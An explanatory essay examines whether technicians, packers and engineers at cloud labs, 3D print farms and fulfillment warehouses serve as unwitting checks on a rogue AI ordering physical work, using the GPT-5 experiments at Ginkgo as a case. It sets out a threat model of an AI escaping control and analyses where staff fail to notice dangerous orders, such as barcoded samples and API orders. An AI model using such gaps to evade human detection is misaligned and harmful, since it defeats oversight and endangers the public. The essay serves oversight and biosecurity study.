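# Human staff inside automated labs, print farms and warehouses as unwitting checks on rogue AI

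## How automated physical services work and why their staff matter

Some companies take orders for physical work over the internet. A biologist can order an experiment from a laboratory in another city, a designer can order a plastic part without owning a printer, and an online shop can ship parcels without renting a warehouse. The companies advertise these services as automated, and machines do much of the work, but people still load samples, collect finished parts and pack boxes. While doing this, they sometimes see what a customer has ordered.

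A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organization. Because it is software, it cannot mix chemicals or carry a box, but it could pay one of these companies to do so. A technician or packer might then notice something wrong with the order and stop it, although nobody hired that person to look out for dangerous customers. Such a worker is an unwitting check. Order screening is a deliberate check, in which software or assigned staff review what a customer orders or who the customer is. One argument about AI risk holds that unwitting checks hinder rogue AIs today, and that automation is removing them.

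### Three services and an ordinary order for each

A cloud lab is a laboratory whose customers specify experiments through software, for machines and staff to carry out. The US government's definition, given in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, begins "highly automated research laboratory", which is a little vague about the degree of automation. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) calls such labs "fully automated" in its summary and "fully (or mostly) automated" in the box that defines the term. The staff who matter to the argument do the work that is not automated.

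Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, has a cloud lab. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes one-armed robots there, each in a glass case, and a big screen showing every robot's tasks for the day. Customers have been able to order through a web browser since March 2, 2026, when Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced remote access to more than 70 instruments.

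A typical order at Ginkgo tests whether a stretch of DNA will yield the protein it codes for. The customer sends the sequence, and the lab tests it in a mixture that contains cells' protein-making machinery but no living cells. Within ten days the customer gets a pass or a fail, with images of the gel that shows the result. The test costs $39 a sample, according to Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*. Ginkgo wrote this guide for AI systems that place orders through its API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to Ginkgo's software.

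Cloud labs compete with contract research organizations, companies that carry out experiments for clients using mainly human labor. Clients of these companies have to tell the staff what experiment to do. A cloud lab's customer writes the detailed instructions instead, and the provider does not necessarily know what is running on its machines, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* pointed out in 2019. At the time, the cloud lab Transcriptic charged about half as much as a conventional contract research organization.

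A print farm runs many 3D printers at once to make parts from files that customers upload. Slant 3D, in Boise, Idaho, has designed its largest farm for 3,000 machines, its president Gabe Bentz said in an interview, *Gabe Bentz brings 3D printing power to the people* (Hanna, 2025). Its printers build parts from layers of melted plastic, and each part has to fit inside an 8-inch cube. Suppose a designer uploads a cookie cutter, learns that Slant 3D will make it for $3, and offers it for $10 on Etsy, an online marketplace. When somebody buys one, Slant 3D prints it and ships it within about two to five days, without the designer ever handling it.

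A fulfillment service stores, packs and ships goods for other sellers but makes nothing itself. Amazon's is called Multi-Channel Fulfillment, and Amazon's *Multichannel Fulfillment (MCF)* describes an ordinary order in four steps. A merchant ships stock to Amazon's warehouses, a shopper buys an item on the merchant's own website, Amazon picks and packs it, and the parcel goes out for delivery in three business days, or two with a faster service.

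### The four stages of an order

Brockmann and colleagues, who study how export controls apply to cloud labs, describe three steps in using one. First, the customer contracts with the provider and prepares the experiment. The lab then runs it while the customer follows along, and finally the customer retrieves the results. The first step includes both opening an account and describing the job. Separating these gives four stages that also fit print farms and warehouses. At any stage a person may handle, see or discuss the order, and each such moment is a touchpoint.

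Customers start by setting up an account and a contract. Brockmann and colleagues write that cloud labs generally ask for personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and a means of payment. Transcriptic asked for much the same in 2019 and dealt only with commercial addresses. Amazon requires merchants new to its fulfillment service to provide a tax document, a business license or a state document with a seal (Amazon, 2025). Ginkgo, Slant 3D and Amazon also take orders through an API, so a customer's software can submit a job without a person filling out a form.

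Next, the customer describes the job in a form that software can read, and software checks it. At Ginkgo, an AI agent named EstiMate reads a protocol written in ordinary language and replies at once with a price and a judgment on whether the lab's machines can run it. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues applied much stricter checks when they connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's lab and let it design experiments on protein production. Each design had to satisfy rules about the layout of the plate (a tray of tiny wells), the controls, the number of repeats and the permitted volumes of each ingredient. Such rules check only whether the machines can do a job. Checking what the job is for falls to order screening, and Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some cloud labs have begun to screen the types of experiment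 that customers request.

Print farms and warehouses have their own versions of this stage. In early 2020, engineers at Slant 3D worked with the customer on each model before it joined the production run, according to TCT's *Slant 3D CEO on building the world's biggest 3D printer farm*. TCT's *Slant 3D launches API to connect 3D print farm to online marketplaces* describes another route, in which the customer's software sends a file of the shape and its settings through an API. Slant 3D then "slices" the file, converting it into layers that a printer can lay down. Amazon's merchants fill in a listing for each product with its category, weight and dimensions, at least one picture, and safety details about batteries and hazardous materials.

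The third stage is the physical work, which in a cloud lab begins with materials from the customer or the lab's own stock. Ginkgo's robots are carts that each hold one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator. An arm on the cart moves plates in and out of the instrument, and a track carries the plates between carts. Smith and colleagues report that in the GPT-5 project these machines processed 480 plates with 29,527 different reaction mixtures in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals for the same work, 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. People mostly prepared the reagents and supplies and moved them on and off the system. Many cloud labs show customers their data almost as it comes in, and often let them adjust the experiment partway.

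At Slant 3D, a printer ejects each finished part and starts the next. Bentz told Hanna that the machines can do this indefinitely on a production job, and that "people come by and collect the bins."

The last stage is the return of data or goods. The difference matters because goods need a person or machine to pack them and a carrier to take them away. Ginkgo's $39 test returns only a file, but some of its services at $149 a sample also include the purified protein. Warehouse orders always end in a parcel, usually soon after the order is placed. Amazon expects to ship a standard order within two business days, which leaves little time to stop it. The merchant may no longer be able to cancel once the item is in its box, and Amazon offers merchants no way to intercept a parcel after it has left.

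### Why a rogue AI might be a customer

A rogue AI would have no people directing it, or would have slipped out of their control. Ordering an experiment does not by itself make an AI rogue. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the term self-driving laboratory for a system that chooses, runs and analyzes physical experiments by itself within a set field, and such systems do this for the people who built them. GPT-5 also worked under human direction in Ginkgo's lab, where researchers gave it its goal, read its notes, and changed the chemical stocks and methods when results were poor. An AI tool used by a criminal is not rogue either, because a person still directs the work, even if the order that reaches the lab looks the same as a rogue AI's.

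Such a system would buy physical work rather than acquire its own machines mostly because machines are expensive and owning them means dealing with more people. In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that 90 percent of biologists still moved liquids by hand, and attributed this to the price of robots. An AI that wanted its own laboratory would also need a building, willing suppliers, and technicians to install and repair the equipment. A cloud lab has already made those arrangements and charges by the sample. Bentz makes a similar pitch to human designers, who can sell a product through Slant 3D without buying a printer or paying anything in advance.

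In May 2025, Brockmann and colleagues similarly argued that a human group with little money might use a cloud lab to seek a chemical or biological weapon because it would need less time and fewer qualified people. They added that a customer still needs some bench experience to set up an experiment well and understand how it might fail. The GPT-5 project has since shown that an AI can do much of the customer's work. The model's designs cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result. OpenAI's staff noted that people still had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling, so the AI was limited more by its inability to do physical work than by a lack of ideas.

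An AI that already controlled capable robots or had human helpers would have less use for these services, and the services can't supply everything. Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud lab could contribute to the development and testing of a weapon, but consider it highly unlikely that one could produce agents on a military scale without detection. A print farm may make only small plastic parts. The concern is that purchased work might provide some steps of a larger plan, though other obstacles would remain.

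### The argument in five premises

The concern about staff and automation can now take a more exact form:

1. These services need people to handle orders.
2. Some of those people would notice a dangerous or strange order.
3. Noticing would get the order stopped.
4. Automation is removing these people or narrowing what they see.
5. Nothing equally good replaces them.

The conclusion is that a rogue AI will meet fewer obstacles as automation advances.

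Premises (1), (2) and (3) together amount to the claim that an obstacle exists today, and (4) and (5) to the claim that it is going away and leaving a gap. Any one premise can be false while the others are true, and the consequences depend on which one is false.

If a service could take an order from upload to delivery with nobody involved, premise (1) would fail there, and further automation would have no check to remove. Premise (2) could fail even where many people work, because a worker is a check only if they can see enough of an order to judge it and have some way to stop it. A person who handles sealed plates all day may see very little.

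Staff can also notice a problem without stopping the work, so (2) and (3) need separate evidence. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes an example from the GPT-5 project. After researchers gave the model some new ingredients, it tried to fit in so many that it set the amount of water in the mixture below zero. Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem but ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. Because the order was harmless and their fix was sensible, we can infer little about how they would treat a dangerous order.

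The trend in premise (4) has two parts, and one could happen without the other. A company might keep all its staff but show each of them less of the order, or it might cut staff and leave the remaining few with a better view than anyone had before. Premise (5) is about substitutes for the staff. If order screening caught dangerous orders more reliably than packers and technicians ever did, losing their unwitting check would not reduce safety, and the conclusion would fail even if the other four premises were true.

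The answers may also differ between services. A technician preparing reagents for an experiment and a packer boxing a lamp are in very different positions to judge what they are handling, so the argument could hold for a cloud lab but fail for a warehouse.

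## When a worker counts as a check on orders

A technician or packer stops a dangerous order only if four conditions hold:

1. The worker sees something informative about the order.
2. The worker recognizes it as wrong.
3. The worker reports it or acts on it.
4. This happens in time, and the worker or whoever hears the report has the power to stop the order.

A worker stops a bad order only by seeing what it involves, recognizing the problem, reporting it, and doing so in time. Suppose a customer asks a cloud lab to grow a microbe that the lab has no permit to handle. The technician who unpacks the sample may find only a barcode on the tube and have no way to tell what it holds. If the tube carries the microbe's name, the technician may not know that the permit excludes it. A technician who does know may assume that a manager approved the job, and say nothing. Another may tell the manager,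 but only after the lab has sent out the results. In all four cases, the customer still gets the results. So the chance that a worker stops an order can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets similar conditions for a person who supervises an AI system: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Someone who can only watch, or whose stop button is broken, does not qualify. Self-control includes attention, so supervision fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The same could easily happen to a technician who loads plates all day and isn't looking for trouble anyway.

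### Seeing, acting and acting in time

In the psychological model of bystanders that *Empowering bystanders* applies to academic bullying, a person who recognizes a problem must also accept responsibility and decide how to help before acting. People in groups often don't accept responsibility because each expects somebody else to take charge. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* cites findings that 68 percent of people notice online bullying when it happens, but only 10 percent directly intervene.

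*Guardians on Guardianship* (Reynald, 2010) found a smaller gap in interviews with 255 residents of 13 neighborhoods in and near The Hague about suspicious events on their streets. Fifteen percent said they paid no attention to the street. Among the rest, 20 percent would ignore a suspicious event or just keep watching it. That leaves about two-thirds who watch and would also act, without accounting for whether they would recognize a burglar or get help in time. The residents were describing what they would do outside their own homes, and a packer has less reason to care about a stranger's parcel. But many residents held back for fear of getting hurt, whereas a packer can usually tell a supervisor without physical danger.

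Early research on crime prevention assumed that a guardian's presence was often enough to prevent crime, but *Reactive guardianship* notes that more recent work expects guardians to act. Presence can deter a burglar who is afraid of being seen, whereas a rogue AI that orders over the internet is never in the building. A worker could deter it only if it expected someone to look at the order and object. The AI might overestimate how likely staff are to do this and hold back needlessly, but that possibility is not much to rely on.

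Chemical engineers have worked out the timing condition in some detail, because they sometimes count a person who answers an alarm as a safeguard, or "independent protection layer" (IPL). *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) adds up the time a worker needs to detect a problem, decide what to do and do it. If the total exceeds the time left before the accident becomes unavoidable, the worker does not count as a safeguard. If the worker would find the problem only on a four-hourly round, the calculation must allow at least four hours for detection alone. The deadline for stopping an order that ships as a parcel is usually when the carrier collects it. If the order returns only data, the deadline is when the lab releases the results.

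Bridges and colleagues also report 98 drills at three companies, in which someone handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator passed, with average times of about two to seven minutes against limits of 10 to 30. But the drills started with the card, so they did not test whether the operator would have noticed the alarm. The operators had also trained for these alarms, and the method gives no credit to a person who must diagnose a novel fault. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a similar standard in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which calls for more documentation, training and testing for these alarms than for ordinary ones.

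No unwitting check would meet such standards, because nobody has trained or tested the worker for the task. This is a good reason not to design a service around unwitting checks, although they may still stop some orders.

### Screeners, approvers and accomplices

In *Those Who Discourage Crime*, the criminologist Marcus Felson distinguishes employees by how much of their job is preventing crime. A receptionist who admits visitors has assigned responsibility, and might be fired if a crime occurs on the premises. An accountant in a department store has only diffuse responsibility, but on the way to lunch might see somebody hovering near goods that shoplifters like and ask, "May I help you?" A worker who screens orders has assigned responsibility, while one who serves as an unwitting check is more like the accountant. Felson expects people with diffuse responsibility to act less often and less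 directly than those with assigned responsibility. And if three people have to talk before anyone confronts the offender, the offender may already be gone.

An employer or a law can turn an unwitting check into order screening by giving the worker instructions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be made into explosives. Sellers must ensure that their sales staff know which products contain these chemicals and what the law requires. A sales assistant who might once have felt uneasy and done nothing now has a list of warning signs to work from. Sellers may refuse a suspicious sale, and must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night.

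A human approver is someone who must consent before a process continues, such as a manager who signs off every new protocol. The main difference from an unwitting check, such as a packer, is that orders wait for the approver's consent but go out unless the packer objects. If both are away, the approver's orders pile up, while whoever is covering the shift sends out the packer's orders. An approver who signs without reading adds nothing, and Sterz and colleagues point to evidence that people sometimes rely too heavily on automated systems and miss their errors.

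An informed accomplice knows that an order is dangerous and helps anyway. They may see and recognize more than anyone else in the building, but they choose not to report it. The requirement of right intentions is meant to exclude them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four requirements, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. A worker who handles a dangerous order without realizing it is not an accomplice, just someone whose labor the AI has bought.

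### Dependence and detection

Human labor is a bottleneck that limits how much a rogue AI can get done, even if the workers never notice anything. If the technicians at a cloud lab can load 40 plates a day, a customer who orders 400 will wait at least ten days, whatever is in the plates.

Human staff can provide two protections, dependence and detection. Dependence means the service cannot work without people, and detection means people notice a bad order and stop it. Brockmann and colleagues give some reasons why cloud labs still depended on people in 2025. The labs lacked robots for certain techniques, and remote access was no substitute for a person who watches an experiment at the bench and catches mistakes early.

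Dependence on workers is a crude check because it holds back a cancer researcher as much as a rogue AI, and it normally delays work rather than preventing it. A company can also loosen the limit by hiring. But dependence requires no judgment from anybody, so a worker who is tired, ignorant or deceived provides as much of it as an expert does. In the extreme case, if all the staff stopped coming to work, the service would close, and an AI that relied on it would have to find another way to get the work done. Detection is much more selective because, when it works, it stops the bad order without holding back the cancer researcher.

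A company can change either protection, detection or dependence on workers, without changing the other. If a lab replaces readable labels with barcodes but keeps all its technicians, it loses detection and still depends on them just as much. If a lab replaces a technician who saw only barcodes with a conveyor belt, it depends less on workers and loses no detection, because it had none. Hiring someone to review orders improves detection without changing how many people must handle each plate.

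The distinction between detection and dependence matters for the argument about rogue AI because the argument's premises about noticing and stopping orders bear only on detection. If packers almost never noticed anything, the case for them as a check would fail, but a warehouse that could not ship without them would still be a bottleneck. An observer could measure dependence by timing how long the machines run with nobody present, whereas measuring detection would take something like a test with planted orders.

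### The item, the pattern and the customer

An order can look wrong because of the item, the customer, or the pattern of orders it belongs to, and few workers can see all three.

The item is the thing the customer wants made, tested or shipped. To judge it, a worker must see the contents and know enough to understand them. A worker might recognize a toxin's name on a bottle, but many biological materials carry no such clue. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filters on AI tools for protein design cannot judge designs well, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. They propose checking customers instead, under a three-tier scheme inspired by anti-money-laundering rules. A technician who sees only a tube of clear liquid has less information than software with the full design, and so is very unlikely to be able to tell what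 a protein does.

A pattern is wrong when each order looks ordinary but the orders' size, frequency or combination does not. US law requires companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to run a system that identifies suspicious orders. The DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* lists orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or substantially different from a normal pattern. These stand out only to someone who knows what is normal. A resident in Reynald's study said you need to have lived on the street for some years to know what is suspicious there. A packer who handles a small share of a warehouse's parcels never becomes that familiar with any one customer, while the company's software records every order. Large quantities may be easier for a person to notice, which is consistent with Brockmann and colleagues' doubt that anyone could make weapons on a military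 scale in a cloud lab unnoticed.

How a customer behaves can be a warning sign. The European Union's rules on explosives precursors list five warning signs, four of which concern the buyer: being unclear about the intended use, being unable to explain it plausibly, refusing to prove identity, and insisting on unusual payment methods. The fifth is ordering quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use. Only someone who deals with the buyer can notice the first four. In a cloud lab or print farm, that would be sales staff, support staff or engineers, but there may be no such person when an order arrives through an API.

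Order screening can combine these kinds of evidence. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that cloud labs screen both the genetic material and the protocol for hazards, and verify that the customer is legitimate. A worker who serves as an unwitting check has only the evidence they happen to see while doing the job.

### Five hard cases

A technician who moves barcoded plates is the clearest example of a worker whom a lab depends on but who can't detect a harmful order. Software uses the barcode to identify the plate, but the technician can't learn anything from it. The technician might notice a leak or an odd color but couldn't connect it to a customer's purpose. At the cloud lab company Strateos, according to The Guardian, magnetic conveyor belts and robot arms moved the samples, so that lab needed fewer workers without losing much of a check. A technician who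 moves plates may be better able to notice a harmful order an hour later, when preparing reagents from bottles with readable labels. Whether a worker acts as a check therefore depends more on the task than on the job title.

A packer who handles sealed boxes can read the address and feel the weight, but these are weak evidence of a problem because many honest customers send heavy boxes to unfamiliar places. A leak or a smell is stronger evidence, and the packer can probably set that box aside before the carrier arrives. This packer can therefore catch badly packed hazards but would hardly ever notice a dangerous item in good packaging. Someone who puts loose goods into boxes might do better, because they see the item itself.

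An engineer who helps a client write a protocol comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The engineer knows the field, hears the client explain the purpose, and can object before any work begins. The engineer's main weakness is a lack of independence. Bridges and colleagues refuse to count an operator as a safeguard against that operator's own mistake, because whatever caused the mistake may still be present later. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has accepted a false explanation and spent a week on the protocol is unlikely to catch the problem when the results come in, so the lab would need another person to check them. If the company tells its engineers to question every client about intended use, they are doing order screening, even if it feels informal.

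A repairer sees the machine but none of the orders. The machine stops without repairs, so the service depends on this person, perhaps more than on anybody who loads plates. Repairers are less useful for detection. They might find a residue that should not be there, but usually after the experiment has finished, and they would need help to learn whose it was. A template in the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2026) includes maintenance workers among the outsiders who might need to enter a laboratory holding dangerous material. The aim is to manage their access, which is sensible, but a lab that limits what repairers can see for this reason also limits what they can report.

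The last case is a worker who refuses a job as unsafe without suspecting the customer, such as a technician who won't open a container because its label is missing. The refusal counts as an unwitting check if it stops a dangerous order, because the worker has to recognize that something is wrong without having to work out that anyone means harm. But such refusals mainly protect the people in the room. A plastic part can be safe to print and harmful in use, and nobody on the floor would have grounds to refuse it. Staff may also drop a safety objection once they have dealt with the hazard. When GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water, Ginkgo's technicians treated it as an error in the recipe, and fixing it gave them no reason to ask what the experiment was for.

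## What people still do inside cloud labs

Cloud lab staff handle the first sales call, negotiate the contract, adapt the protocol to the machines, unpack samples, prepare reagents, load instruments, fix faults and ship whatever the customer wants back. The staff who negotiate contracts and adapt protocols usually learn the most about what a customer is trying to do. People on the laboratory floor handle the material but may not know who ordered it or why.

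### Who works in the labs

Emerald Cloud Lab, which dates from 2010, is one of the few companies that sell access to a cloud lab. Its home page, *Transcend the LAB*, describes cloud labs as "fully software controlled" but only "highly automated". People do the work that isn't automated.

In 2022 a journalist toured Emerald's lab near San Francisco at one in the morning through a telepresence robot that the chief executive, Brian Frezza, steered from home. More than 100 pieces of equipment filled the benches, and no scientists were there. A few people in blue coats followed instructions on screens attached to their trolleys and kept the instruments stocked with reagents and samples. They also did jobs that robots couldn't, such as lifting large containers of liquid and unwrapping samples that came in the mail.

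Most of these workers had come from Amazon. Emerald first hired scientists and lab technicians, but they had too little to do and found the work stifling. The former Amazon employees worked out better, and Frezza said Emerald paid them double their old wages. Emerald still depended on people as much as before, but the change probably weakened detection, because even a bored biochemist is more likely than a former packer to recognize the name of a toxin.

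Emerald's more recent job advertisements are for a lab in Austin, Texas. The company cut 30 jobs and closed its San Francisco offices because it couldn't find a suitable building in the area, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices*. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III* offers floor staff $18 to $24 an hour for 12.5-hour shifts. Applicants should be comfortable in production, fulfillment or manufacturing, and able to follow detailed written instructions with little supervision. Emerald prefers but does not require experience in a laboratory or a regulated factory. So it seems to have kept hiring warehouse workers after the move.

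In June 2026 Emerald was also advertising for on-site engineers with at least five years' experience in the life sciences or a similarly regulated field, including one for the night shift. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Scientific Operations Engineer I* calls them the "boots on the ground" who fix bugs, instrument errors and setup mistakes. They learn every type of experiment that Emerald offers, and the code that connects customers to the physical lab. An operator with doubts about a sample might therefore have somebody in the building to ask, even at night.

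Emerald's software also runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) described it as a future $40 million building with more than 200 instruments, and Arias and Taylor, in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, expected it to open in spring 2024. Brockmann and colleagues date the lab to 2021, which was probably when the project began. Rebecca Doerge, the dean of science, planned to base no scientists there, only about half a dozen technicians to help it run around the clock. If they were the whole workforce and each worked 40 hours a week, one or two people would be on the floor at a time.

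Carnegie Mellon University's 2024 job advertisement *Scientific Operations* describes the university's cloud lab as available every hour of the year and able to run anything that Emerald's Austin lab can. Little evidence is available about the lab in 2026, and its staffing may have changed since the advertisement.

Strateos, formerly Transcriptic, offered customers a set of predefined procedures, mostly for drug development, whereas Emerald gives them a broad range of instruments, according to Arias and Taylor. Strateos then announced that it would focus on building cloud labs at customers' own sites. In early 2026 it was still making that shift and still ran two automated labs in California.

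Ginkgo sells labs to customers as well as time in its own. Chowdhry reported in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo was buying one for its research center in Massachusetts. A lab like this is less useful to a rogue AI trying to buy experiments, because the lab has no outside customers. Its staff would also be working on their own employer's projects, and would know much more about them than an operator at Emerald knows about a customer's.

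### From the contract to the parcel

Sales staff learn who the customer is, how they will pay and roughly what they want to do. At Emerald they probably learn a lot, because its contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and few companies would sign a contract that large without talking to the customer. In the online discussion *What's holding back outsourcing to cloud labs*, someone hoping to run a small nonprofit lab complained that even the discounted price was $24,000 a month, billed annually, or $288,000 a year. But sales staff talk to the customer before any sample arrives, so they have to rely on what the customer tells them and whatever they can verify.

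Carnegie Mellon also offers a training course. According to the university, a $100,000 donation pays for 20 people to earn a certificate and start independent research. That is $5,000 each. An instructor who spends time with a user might notice that they seem evasive or oddly ignorant of biology, but has less reason to ask what experiments they will run the following year.

Staff learn the most about an experiment when they help adapt its protocol. Each lab has its own instruments and programming language, so a procedure that works at an ordinary bench usually needs rewriting, and the provider's engineers help. Arias and Taylor, who build tiny structures out of DNA, found that a common instrument at Emerald could not be used with the custom solutions they needed. Emerald changed some of its software functions to support their research, though it was less likely to make large changes. An engineer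 can hardly do this work without learning what the experiment involves, and will often hear what it is for.

These exchanges may become shorter. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested a software framework that lets AI agents control different kinds of instruments, from the AI company Anthropic and the Janelia Research Campus. A team that had taken months to set up an experiment did it in hours, according to Goodlede's *AI system helps lab devices 'talk' with each other*, a summary of a Nature News report. An engineer who would have spent months with a client might spend an afternoon, or not meet the client at all.

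The person who unpacks a mailed sample sees the sender, the label and the condition of the package. At Emerald, DNA strands can come from the customer or directly from the manufacturer, and the unpacker can compare the label with the software's description of what each sample contains. A sample from abroad may come with more paperwork, because sending a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical to a cloud lab in another country may require an export license, as Brockmann and colleagues point out. None of this paperwork has to include the purpose of the experiment.

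The person who prepares reagents reads the names on bottles and measures out the contents, so they could notice a rare or toxic ingredient. But most ingredients are salts, buffers and sugars that biologists use for almost everything, and Emerald already stocks many of them. The preparer might be able to guess the type of experiment from the full list, but may have no reason to see the customer's name.

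Operators who load and unload instruments see containers and a screen showing the next instruction. At Emerald they also carry out steps that the lab hasn't automated, which brings them closer to the material, but they would still find it hard to notice that an experiment looks wrong. Arias and Taylor write that trained researchers constantly check their own work at the bench, often out of habit, and that they felt the lack of these checks when somebody else ran their experiments. An operator who doesn't know what the mixture should look like can't easily make the same checks. Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples to software faults and to mishandling by operators.

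A fault can lead an expert to look at an order again. The engineer who investigates may read the code, inspect the sample and ask the customer what should have happened. Arias and Taylor relied on Emerald's troubleshooting staff, but often neither side could find the cause, and they had to repeat the experiment. Detection through troubleshooting depends on luck, because staff don't investigate experiments that run smoothly in this way.

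Some people now fix faults from home. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new materials for its own researchers rather than for customers, and runs overnight with nobody inside. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots stop and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Because the student knows the research, little understanding of the experiment is lost by working remotely. A contractor watching a stranger's experiment through the same cameras would understand little beyond the fault itself.

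When an order returns more than data, the last step is shipping. Arias and Taylor needed microscope images that Emerald couldn't provide, so their workflow relied on the lab to ship them the DNA structures. A shipping clerk learns the destination and the stated contents. If a controlled product is going abroad, the provider may again need an export license, and someone then has to establish what the product is and who will receive it. Brockmann and colleagues warn that young biotechnology companies often know little about these rules and have few staff to apply them.

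### GPT-5 at Ginkgo

A project published in February 2026, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's lab, shows how much of this work people still do in a lab its operators call autonomous. The goal was to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. Each mixture contained DNA coding for the protein, a lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and many salts, sugars and other ingredients. Smith and colleagues chose a protein that glows green so a machine could measure how much each mixture made.

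GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 microliters. A plate had room for 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls. Not every design passed the software's checks, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's machines filled the plates, incubated them, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analyzed the results, wrote notes and designed the next round. There were six rounds in six months, and people changed something in most of them, as this table from the figures in Smith and colleagues shows:

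| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed or supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Altered the stock solutions so that machines could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it wanted, and bought those they could find |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding the new reagents; afterwards changed the DNA and improved the lysate |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more data and the best earlier study |
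| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Wrote a rubric for ranking GPT-5's designs |

The published totals are inconsistent. The six rounds add up to 480 plates, as the preprint's results section reports, but to 28,008 mixtures, not the 29,527 reported there. The preprint's discussion section repeats the larger totals that OpenAI announced. Neither the preprint nor the announcement explains the extra 100 plates, which may have been tests outside the six rounds. The figure of 480 has better support, and Smith and colleagues use it to calculate how often GPT-5 made mistakes.

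GPT-5's best mixture made a gram of the protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best earlier mixture, and produced 27 percent more protein per liter. However, these figures come from small tubes that people filled by hand. The same mixture made about a tenth as much protein in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached it. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because the largest jump came in round 4, just after people had supplied better DNA, better lysate, new tools and a copy of the study whose results GPT-5 was meant to beat.

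The abstract mentions little human work beyond handling reagents and supplies. The preprint's statement of who did what is more informative:

- Seven people made the DNA template, and an outside company then produced it in bulk.
- Eight prepared the lysate, which meant growing bacteria, washing and freezing them, and breaking them open.
- Five prepared stock solutions of the reagents, and two purified the protein used as a standard.
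- Eight loaded and unloaded the machines and did the manual experiments.
- Two wrote the protocols that the machines followed, and four wrote the software that connected GPT-5 to the lab.
- Five helped with software problems during the experiments, and six monitored the lab remotely.

Some people appear more than once. All the authors worked or had worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI. Both companies had an interest in making the lab look autonomous, so I trust this list more than the abstract.

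GPT-5's notes on the first round prompted some of the manual work. They described the variation between copies of the same mixture as too high, at more than 40 percent in some cases. Staff diluted several stock solutions, replaced one ingredient with a shorter-chain version and made another more alkaline so it would stay dissolved. They tested by hand whether the new solutions formed solids and whether the machine dispensed them properly. Variation on a typical plate fell to 17 percent.

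GPT-5 also requested more than 20 new reagents, but could use only those that people managed to buy. Most of the enzymes it requested were not for sale. Buying gives staff a good chance to detect a rogue AI, because the buyer reads the name of each ingredient and, in this project, the reason GPT-5 gave for requesting it.

The staff in this project knew far more than they would about an ordinary order. Two of the eight people who loaded the machines, Reshma Shetty and Paulina Kanigowska, had helped conceive the study. Yet the lab still ran two faulty plates. One held more liquid than the rules allowed, and a conversion error left only two sugars in every well of the other. Smith and colleagues write that they discovered both faults after the plates had run. But Béchard reports in Scientific American that technicians noticed what seems to be the first fault and went ahead anyway. In both accounts,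 nobody stopped either plate. Two faulty plates out of 480 are too few to show how often staff would miss one.

### How many cloud labs accept strangers

A rogue AI could be a customer only of a lab that sells to outsiders, and people disagree about how many such labs exist. The writer Rob Reid said on a podcast that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud labs. According to a 2026 essay written in reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, scientists and startups could buy access from only a handful, chiefly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo. By the essay's account, Emerald and Ginkgo also had few customers, and anyone who wanted to make a pathogen would face awkward conversations with staff about their goals.

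RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* lists an April 2025 paper that covers 15 cloud labs worldwide. According to the essay, most of the 15 appear to be private organizations' internal platforms. If so, the two counts are compatible, since RAND included labs that run experiments remotely whether or not outsiders can hire them. The smaller count is the relevant one for an AI trying to place an order.

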